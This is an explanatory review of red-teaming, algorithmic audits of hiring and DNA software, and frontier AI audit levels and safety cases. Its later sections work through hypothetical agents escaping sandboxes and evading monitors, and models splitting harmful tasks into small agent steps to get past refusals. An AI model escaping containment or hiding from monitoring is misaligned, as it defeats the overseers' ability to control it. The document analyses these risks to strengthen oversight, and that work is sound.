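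Singh and colleagues see this as a general limit of public red-teaming. Members of the public can criticise a finished system but have little say in what companies build. The researchers ask whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". That depends partly on what happens to the results. If the company uses the results only to improve its model, the volunteers have given it free labour. If the volunteers can also discuss the results, publish them and demand a reply, they gain some influence over the company.

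One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees, who helped organise a public exercise, said that safety needs to be "defined continuously by a broad range of people". But broad participation will not always produce agreement. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Observers traced this to a hidden instruction meant to stop the model from drawing, for example, only white men as chief executives. Some people thought models should not repeat historical bias, while others objected to the erasure of history. More testers would have revealed this disagreement sooner, but Google would still have had to decide what its model should draw.

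### The case for confidential testing by experts

Public testing is a bad idea for some harms. Volunteers cannot tell whether a model's advice on making a pathogen is accurate, and teaching them to tell would itself be dangerous. Experts can judge how much a model's answer would help an attacker. They can also spend months testing an unreleased version without safeguards, which a developer could not responsibly give to a crowd. If they find a flaw, keeping it secret gives the developer time to fix it before others can exploit it.

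Confidentiality may also make people more honest. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people share less about possible weaknesses if they regard red-teaming as an audit. An engineer who expects to be named in a public report has a reason not to mention a shortcut she took. Majumdar and colleagues make a similar point when they ask for openness without blame.

These arguments justify secrecy only for dangerous details. A developer could say which risks its experts examined, which they left out, how long they worked and what access they had, without giving an attacker any useful instructions. It could also publish the standard it had set for failure and say whether the model failed by that standard. Fazelpour and colleagues ask for this kind of openness about targets, testers and criteria, together with independent oversight and, in some cases, democratic input. They warn that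 without it, companies can use loosely defined tests to certify their own products.

Experts and the public are suited to different parts of red-teaming. The bank could hire chemists to test whether its chatbot will help with weapons, and keep their transcripts secret. It could also pay Spanish-speaking customers to test the chatbot's loan advice and help decide which mistakes are serious. It could publish those findings, since very little in them would be useful to a criminal.

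Neither group can do much if the bank can ignore it. Feffer and colleagues observe that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to release the product, while an outside team may recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. They suggest using both, provided the organisation must disclose the testers' recommendations. A customer could then see whether the bank had launched its chatbot against the testers' advice.

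## Algorithmic audits: measuring disparity and compliance

A bank that hires a red team to test its chatbot can read the findings and launch the chatbot anyway. Auditors try to make bad findings harder to ignore by holding someone responsible for meeting a stated expectation, such as equal selection rates for men and women or compliance with a law. An audit can therefore end in a clear pass or fail, but how much a pass shows about safety depends on the expectation.

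### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target". The assessor has to compare the target with "articulated expectations", and the stated or implied aim has to be accountability. This definition excludes some work that people call auditing and also covers some work that goes by other names.

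An internal review can qualify, because Birhane and colleagues only require the auditors to be separate from the team that engineered the system. The bank's compliance department could audit its chatbot, but the engineers who built it would not be independent. This test is generous, since the compliance staff and the engineers may answer to the same directors. Birhane and colleagues accept that a company may retaliate against its own auditors, censor them, or push them to narrow their results until they mean little.

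They call anyone with a contract with the audited organisation an "internal auditor", even an outside firm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) would classify the same firm as external, as long as it had rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The bank could therefore truthfully describe such a firm's audit as either internal or external.

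Birhane and colleagues also count journalists' investigations as audits. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess criminal defendants. The reporters had a named target and wanted to hold people accountable for it, and Birhane and colleagues regard their work as a model for the field. Lam and colleagues exclude such investigations because they think an auditor needs formal access to the system. Their rule makes sense for certification, since nobody should certify a system they could not inspect. It is odd as a general definition, because a company could prevent any audit of its product by refusing access.

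A benchmark paper usually doesn't count as an audit. Researchers who measure bias in a model they trained for the purpose have no real product to assess and nobody to hold accountable. They come closer to an audit if they test a widely used open-source model as a stand-in for commercial products. One team audited the exam-monitoring software Proctorio this way, by testing OpenCV, the open-source software it is built on. The same table of error rates could appear in a benchmark paper or an audit, depending on what the researchers wanted it to achieve. Birhane and colleagues allow that aim to be implicit, so readers sometimes have to guess what it was.

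### Discrimination tests and inspections

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the two main roots of algorithmic auditing through the social sciences, accounting and workplace safety. The two roots lead to different ideas of what counts as a failure.

Social scientists have run field experiments called "audit studies" since the 1950s, often to detect discrimination that nobody would admit to. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except that some had white-sounding names and others Black-sounding names. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. In this tradition, a difference in treatment counts as failure, and researchers can find it without the employers' cooperation.

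Mökander places Gender Shades, a study of software that guesses gender from faces, in the same tradition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published it in 2018 and found the software significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Bertrand and Mullainathan could change the name on a résumé and leave the rest alone, but photographs of two people differ in many ways besides gender and skin tone. Gender Shades is therefore stronger evidence about whom the software failed than about why it failed them. The study still led companies to improve the systems, and Birhane and colleagues credit it with helping to establish algorithmic auditing as a field.

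The other root is inspection. "Audit" comes from the Latin for "a hearing", because Roman officials listened to spoken accounts. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Workplace safety audits similarly became one way to hold employers to account, after unions demanded better conditions in the nineteenth-century factories that injured and killed many workers. A safety auditor checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law, and the business fails if it has broken either.

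Mökander identifies a deep tension between researchers who test for discrimination, who often want to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction, and professional auditors, who mostly produce "comfort". He takes the term from Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997), which calls financial auditing a "ritual of verification". Comfort is useful to investors who cannot inspect a company's books themselves. But Mökander warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security, which may make accidents more likely.

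An employer can pass one kind of audit and fail the other. It could follow every procedure in its hiring policy and still reject far more women than men, or it could treat both equally but keep none of the records the law requires.

### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing, published between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. They wanted to know which audits had consequences, such as a redesigned product, a fine or a ban.

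The academic papers seldom had any effect that the researchers could document. One exception besides Gender Shades was an audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures for training AI, after which its creators withdrew the collection. Most of the academic papers examined a particular product, model or algorithm. Some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of those papers' abstracts, but "accountability" appeared in only 14%. "Accountability" was more common, at 33.3%, in the small group of papers that studied a system together with the people around it, for example by holding workshops with families affected by child-welfare software. Academics also rarely demanded concrete change when they reported their findings.

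Audits by journalists and campaigners had more visible effects. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants, and contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped overturn the algorithm that graded school-leavers' exams. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a court order against welfare cuts that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities.

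According to Birhane and colleagues, the effective audits tended to name a specific target and make a specific demand, and the auditors took their results to people who could act on them, such as judges, regulators and the press. These choices mattered more than whether the audit came before or after release, or whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company. By contrast, critics thought ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue was too general to support any particular allegation or demand. HireVue later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

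The comparison between academics and journalists is somewhat unfair. Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings for every qualifying paper, but chose two of the most prominent news outlets that audit algorithms. Journalism would look effective in such a sample even if most newspaper investigations changed nothing. Birhane and colleagues also note that the effects of academic work often appear only years later. The advice to be specific is still sensible, because a company cannot easily comply with a vague demand and outsiders cannot check whether it has.

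### Working through a bias audit

A bias audit of hiring software measures something very specific. Suppose 400 women and 500 men apply for jobs, and a program selects 120 of the women (30%) and 200 of the men (40%) for interviews. The auditor divides the women's selection rate by that of the most selected group, here men, to get an impact ratio of 30%/40% = 0.75.

That is below the four-fifths (80%) guideline used in American employment practice, so federal agencies would generally regard the ratio as evidence of adverse impact. It would not prove illegal discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the federal agency that enforces employment law calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

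The employer could raise the ratio in several ways, and they are not equally good for the applicants.

| Outcome | Women selected, of 400 | Men selected, of 500 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 120 (30%) | 200 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Eight more women selected | 128 (32%) | 200 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Thirteen fewer men selected | 120 (30%) | 187 (37.4%) | 0.80 |
| Lottery for the same 320 interviews | 142 (35.5%) | 178 (35.6%) | 1.00 |

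Rejecting thirteen more men would satisfy the guideline without helping any women. The lottery would produce the best ratio, about 1.0. If the program ignored the applications and picked 320 people at random, it would choose about 142 women and 178 men on average.

A lottery would nevertheless harm applicants. Suppose 300 of the 900 could do the job well. The program would on average select 107 of them and reject the other 193, whatever their experience, while most of its interviews went to people who could not do the job. Those 193 would lose a fair chance of work, and the employer would have paid for software that picked people at random. The program would fail the White House's 2022 principle that people should be protected from ineffective systems. It would still get a nearly perfect score in a bias audit, because the impact ratio measures whether two groups are rejected equally often,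 regardless of whether the rejections are justified.

The ratio also does not reflect how many people applied. If the program selected 12 of 40 women and 20 of 50 men, the ratio would again be 0.75, but a program with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. With 400 women and 500 men selected at the same rates, chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 500. An auditor who reports only the ratio makes the two results look equally serious.

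Separate ratios for sex and race can also hide a disparity. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the program selects 40 white women, 20 white men, 20 Black women and 40 Black men. The selection rate is 30% for women, men, white applicants and Black applicants, so the sex and race ratios are both 1.0. But Black women and white men are selected at half the rate of the other two groups, a ratio of 0.5. An auditor will find this only by calculating rates for each combination of sex and race.

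### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made this calculation compulsory for employers that use automated tools in certain hiring and promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year and must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

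Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. Whether its tool's ratio is 0.5 or 1.0, an employer complies if it publishes the figure and notifies applicants, and breaks the law if it publishes nothing. The law does not require anyone to fix a biased tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that publication is meant to let applicants avoid employers with unfair tools, which gives employers and software vendors a reason to improve them. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, whether or not they publish anything, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

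Some employers use tools that score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose half the men and half the women score above a median of 50, but those men all score over 70 and those women all score between 51 and 69. The impact ratio is 1.0, but an employer that interviews only people who score over 70 will not interview any women.

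The law also leaves much of the method to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that it is unclear whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision it contributes to. A program might recommend men and women at equal rates to recruiters who then reject more of the women, and an audit of the program alone would miss that disparity. The auditor may also have to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

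### Missing audits and missing applicants

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%).

The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same program differently, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders cannot see how it decided. An employer without a published audit might not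 use a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Hiding a bad result may even be rational, because a discrimination case could cost far more than the fines, and publishing a ratio of 0.5 might help to start one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

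This makes the good results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat the groups similarly, but selective publication could also produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commissioned audits, half got a ratio below 0.8, and nine in ten of those did not publish it. The public would see 50 good results and 5 bad ones, so 91% of the published results would be good, although only half of all the results were.

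Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated assessment, though not necessarily of a kind the law covers.

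Most of the published results did not suggest a violation of the four-fifths rule. But many of the tools could still have violated it, because employers often did not know applicants' sex or race. Suppose an employer selects 136 of 400 women (34%) and 200 of 500 men (40%), a ratio of 0.85. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the employer selected 20 of them. If those 20 were all men and the 80 rejected were all women, the true rates would be 136/480 and 220/520, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. This worst case is unlikely, but an audit that omits those 100 people cannot rule it out.

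Gerchick and colleagues also criticise audits that combine results in unexplained ways, or that make problematic use of "test data" in place of the employer's own records. They conclude that the audits are inadequate evaluations of bias. The ratios can't prove that hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although one of the much more optimistic early news reports said the law required companies to prove this. The audits also don't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could get a perfect score.

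### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible cases of non-compliance, while the department had found one.

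These are only possible violations, because an employer can still argue that the law does not cover its tool. But the gap between 17 and 1 shows that the department knew of few violations partly because of how it looked for them. A summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know exists, so a system that relies on complaints is weakest in these cases.

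Enforcement may become stricter. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and in November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive action from the department, which had more money, more staff and a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission. That warning was about the department's work in general and may not extend to hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but unless the law changes, they would still have no pass mark.

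### Audits of compliance

The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of whether very large online platforms comply with its much longer list of duties. According to Lam and colleagues, the Act also has rules about who can be an auditor. Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform, and argue that such arrangements especially need external reporting and standards for the auditors' conduct.

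In an audit of this kind, a recommendation algorithm that treats two groups of users differently, or makes teenagers miserable, counts as a failure only if the platform has thereby breached a duty under the Act. The result depends heavily on how legislators word each duty. If a platform has to keep a certain harm below a stated level, the auditor must measure the harm. A platform that only has to assess the risk and respond reasonably could pass while the harm continued.

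Compliance auditors can give graded ratings instead of a pass or fail. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses four ratings, from high assurance to very limited assurance, and recommends improvements. It can also punish companies that break the law, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. New York's hiring audits, by contrast, produce a table of ratios without a verdict.

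### DNA software that met its standard

A study of DNA software shows how an audit can meet a standard and still leave important questions untested. American forensic laboratories use "probabilistic genotyping" software to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the DNA results are if a suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. Prosecutors may present this ratio to a jury. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

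Before using such a program, a laboratory has to test it in a process called internal validation. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, describes what this should involve. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat these validations as audits. They compared five validation reports on STRmix, from four laboratories, with the standard. They read its requirements as permissively as they could and found that all five reports could count as compliant. They then compared the reports with the standard's apparent aims.

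An analyst has to tell DNA analysis software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can change the result. In one New York City validation, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of the 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. But the laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the correct number when they tested its sensitivity and specificity. Their tests therefore did not measure how the analyst and the software perform together, which a jury needs to know. The ASB 018 standard calls for laboratories to evaluate what users enter and to measure the software's performance, but it does not clearly require them to do both in the same test.

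Mixtures of relatives' DNA are common in casework and more likely to produce false matches. Three of the five reports described no test designed for such mixtures. Every laboratory measured accuracy only on single-person samples, which are among the easiest to interpret, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable.

The laboratories also avoided describing errors as failures. ASB 018 refers to "predetermined specifications" but does not require laboratories to write any down. In Maryland's validation, the software wrongly pointed towards up to 1.3% of the people whose DNA was not in the sample and missed up to 16% of those whose DNA was. The report still concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although the laboratory had not said beforehand what error rate would be too high. An older New York report described false positives as "not a failure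 of STRmix". Some laboratories wrote that trained analysts would notice such errors, but did not test this.

None of the five used its errors to decide which kinds of sample the software should not analyse. This is the most serious gap, because courts have relied on such limits. In two federal cases, judges excluded results from samples outside the range the laboratory had validated. In another, the judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence. If a laboratory sets no limits, judges have none to enforce, but the laboratory can still claim compliance with the standard when it asks a court to admit its results.

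Jin and colleagues are careful about how far these findings extend. About 91 American laboratories use STRmix, so five reports are a small sample, and a stricter inspector might not have passed them all. Three of the reports date from before the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses about this kind of evidence, so they know it unusually well and may have a professional stake in it. But the study's main claim is that a laboratory told to "address" accuracy or "consider" an analyst's mistakes can comply by doing very little, and a handful of examples is enough to support a claim about what the standard's wording permits.

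### Audit washing and the case for clear criteria

Jin and colleagues describe their case as a contribution to the study of "audit washing", in which an audit gives false assurance by lending credibility to an inadequate system. This can happen without anyone lying. Applicants may take an employer's accurate ratio as proof that its software is fair, and jurors may take a laboratory's accurate claim to comply with a standard as proof that its software is reliable.

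Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", modeled on financial auditing, to make audits more trustworthy. Most of them work for BABL AI, a company that has performed audits under Local Law 144, so they know the practical problems and would also benefit from wider demand for audits. In a criterion audit, the auditor checks a system against public criteria derived from a law or another standard. Each criterion has to be clear enough for the auditor to say definitely whether the system meets it. Auditors need training, accreditation and independence from the client. They announce a result, such as pass or fail, and publish at least enough for readers to understand it.

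In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the auditor checks tests that the company has run itself instead of testing the system directly. They argue that people who run a test are badly placed to judge its quality, so separating the two jobs makes the audit more independent. This approach is also cheaper for large companies that already have internal audit teams. They acknowledge the risk that the auditor will rubber-stamp the company's work. An auditor who sees only the company's documents relies on the company to have tested for the right problems.

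Clear criteria would have helped with the DNA software. If ASB 018 had required laboratories to state a maximum false positive rate in advance and to use analysts' own estimates in every performance test, two of the reports would clearly have failed the second requirement. Jin and colleagues make similar recommendations, including minimum activities that every laboratory must carry out. Laboratories value flexibility because their equipment and cases differ, but a standard can require each laboratory to set a limit while letting it choose the value.

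Clear criteria can still be the wrong ones. The impact ratio is clear, but a tool that selected applicants at random would get a nearly perfect score while ignoring their qualifications. Under Local Law 144, a criterion audit can establish that an employer tested its tool for disparate impact in the proper way. Since the law sets no minimum ratio, a tool with a ratio of 0.5 could pass. An applicant who read only the word "pass" would probably draw the wrong conclusion, and would be more confident in it if the audit looked more professional.

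Accreditation and independence do not solve this problem, because auditors apply criteria that other people have written. Oversight is also limited by what Power, cited by Lam and colleagues, calls the "regress of mistrust", in which people have to trust a company's auditors instead of the company, and those auditors then need auditors of their own. New York already has several layers of oversight. Auditors checked the employers, a city department checked whether the audits existed, the State Comptroller checked the department, and Gerchick and colleagues checked the audits.

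Jin and colleagues suggest including people other than the standard's intended users in writing it. In hiring, that could mean applicants, who would probably ask whether a tool rejects qualified people, as well as whether it rejects men and women equally. In forensics, it could mean defence lawyers. A lawyer whose client has a brother would insist on testing the software on mixtures of relatives' DNA, which a laboratory may see little reason to do.

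## Safety audits of frontier developers and safety cases

Unlike auditors of hiring software in New York, auditors who assess whether a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic handles its models safely have no agreed formula to apply, and the company keeps many of the relevant facts secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit such companies. The auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so the newspaper investigations that Birhane and colleagues count as audits would not qualify. Nor would the work of a company's own audit department, which Brundage and colleagues consider not independent enough.

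Brundage and colleagues propose audits for companies that develop general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best available and keep the weights private. The proposal does not cover a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model. They start with developers because an improvement to one model can benefit many products built on it, but they accept that high-risk uses need separate assessments. The bank could not treat a good audit of OpenAI as evidence that its own chatbot gives sound loan advice in Spanish.

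Some of the paper's 48 authors have a professional interest in the demand for audits. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which all test or assess technology. According to the paper, its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### Which harms the auditor would look for

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to concentrate on harms that they can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. They propose four categories:

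- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud and large-scale disinformation
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or its users' data
- "emergent social phenomena", which arise between people and chatbots, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm

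The framework therefore covers psychological harm, which Fearnley and colleagues wanted AI safety in general to include. It leaves out slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, economic upheaval, or greater vulnerability to power cuts, though Brundage and colleagues do not oppose audits of these risks.

Their examples do not include discrimination. An auditor could count a chatbot's bad advice in Spanish as unintended behaviour, because that category includes errors that harm a user when a system performs unreliably. But its fuller definition also refers to large-scale harm, so another auditor could reasonably ignore the problem.

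Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. Every incident fitted one of the categories, except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's driverless cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. This test is fairly easy to pass, because it excludes minor harms and because a database of incidents is unlikely to include a gradual loss of skills.

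According to Brundage and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover emergent social phenomena, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the companies' own policies cover some of them. An auditor who checked a company only against the two state laws could therefore find full compliance even if the company's chatbot encouraged lonely users to depend on it.

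### Auditing the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error." They describe several ways this can happen. The auditor may examine a well-behaved public product while a riskier model is running inside the company. The company may relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help carry it out as part of an agent that divides the work into small steps. The company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

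To avoid such errors, the lead auditor would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance together. The hardware matters because a secret training run would need a lot of it. If a company had 100,000 chips and its records showed the work of only 70,000, the auditor would have to find out what the other 30,000 were used for.

Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff cut corners. David Robinson, OpenAI's former Safety Transparency Lead, argued after leaving, for example, that the company reacts to problems only when they emerge, with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear industry (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). An auditor could not confirm or refute that by testing a model, but could learn a good deal by interviewing staff and reading records of past decisions.

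The boundary is narrower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU's code. The framework's process for assessing catastrophic and "systemic" risks applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. An auditor who used this document as the standard would look mainly at released products.

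### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can provide. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside the model, plus a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
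| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, safety documents and staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its own rule for this release |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size |
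| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The levels grade the audit, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards were terrible. IEC 61508's safety integrity levels, by contrast, set targets for how reliably a piece of equipment must work.

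Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of "very high" assurance from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. For now, they want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

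Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1 in their survey of practice up to December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They tested a model once, seldom examined the company that developed it, and usually worked under confidential contracts. Some companies did not even name the evaluators they had used. The paper lists METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach AAL-1. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so they have a stake in this grade, although it is the lowest one available.

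The higher levels depend on technology that is not ready. At AAL-3, auditors would need a reliable way to prove how a company trained each model and to detect training runs it had not disclosed. At AAL-4, they would also need chips that can produce proof of the computations they ran, and would destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

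Even a good audit may not reassure the public. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) points out that no outsider can confirm that the system an inspector tested is the one people are using, or that the test transcript is complete. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical "signatures" of the tested and released models. This would give the auditors some evidence that the models match, but everyone else would still have to trust the auditors. Tang contrasts this with proprietary operating systems, whose components have hash values, which are short codes that are calculated from the software and change if anyone alters it.

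### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few companies to audit. An auditor with five clients that pay it equally gets 20% of its fees from each. It could add other kinds of clients, or regulators could accept a higher limit.

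Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on an audit's result, but they do not think this is enough. They want progress by the end of 2026 on making auditors financially independent of the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they require someone other than the audited company to pay. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. Many people with the necessary expertise hold shares in frontier companies, so a complete ban would exclude them.

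### Whether the promise was good enough

An audit of a developer can assess whether the company did what it said it would do and whether that was enough to make its work safe.

Suppose a company promises to stop any training run within 24 hours of an alert that an agent has escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it is supposed to work. An auditor examines all 40 alerts from the past year and finds that the company kept its promise, stopping every run within 19 hours. But if an escaped agent can break into another company's servers in an hour, the promise was far too weak, and the auditor should not call the training safe.

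A second company promises to stop its runs within ten minutes of an alert. It does so for 38 of its 40 alerts and takes half an hour for the other two. It broke its promise, but it is probably safer than the first company. If auditors checked only whether companies kept their promises, they would reward companies for promising less.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to answer both questions, and to use regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures of success instead of accepting the company's. But they acknowledge that no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough for this work. An auditor can establish with some confidence that a company stopped a run after 19 hours, but must use personal judgement to say that 19 hours is too long. The company can make that judgement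 easier to examine by explaining why it believes its precautions are sufficient.

### How a safety case works

Such an explanation is called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For a training run, part of one might read:

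- Claim: an agent is unlikely to escape from its sandbox unnoticed during this run.
- Argument: agents seldom escape, and the monitoring system nearly always detects those that do.
- Evidence about escapes: the company's strongest models tried to escape 1,000 times and succeeded twice.
- Evidence about monitoring: staff simulated 200 escapes, and the system detected 198.

Suppose agents try to escape 10,000 times during the run. At these rates, an average of 20 attempts would succeed, and the monitoring system would miss 1% of those, or 0.2. That is about an 18% chance of at least one unnoticed escape, and the company would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

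A reviewer could accept all the evidence and still reject the argument. The agents that escape may also be the best at hiding, while the simulated escapes may have been easy to spot. If the monitoring system detected only half of the real escapes, it would miss about ten. An auditor who only confirmed that the company had run both tests and reported the results honestly would not find this problem.

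Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters, as did the builders of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In these industries, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the equipment best, has to show how it will meet that goal. This suits a fast-changing technology because a detailed rulebook would soon be out of date.

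Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little robust evidence that this form of regulation works. Industries adopt it mainly because it seems sensible. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

A safety case also does not determine what "safe" means. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which is essentially the engineers' definition. Two companies could present equally rigorous cases that cover different harms and set different limits on the risk.

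### The BIG argument and OpenAI's proposal

Most work on safety cases for frontier AI has focused on whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether people can control it. Habli and colleagues consider this work essential but incomplete, because it mostly leaves out where people will use the model. They propose instead a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument, which covers the ethics of using AI, the whole system around a model, and the model itself. The part about general-purpose models uses the results of red-teaming and independent audits as evidence.

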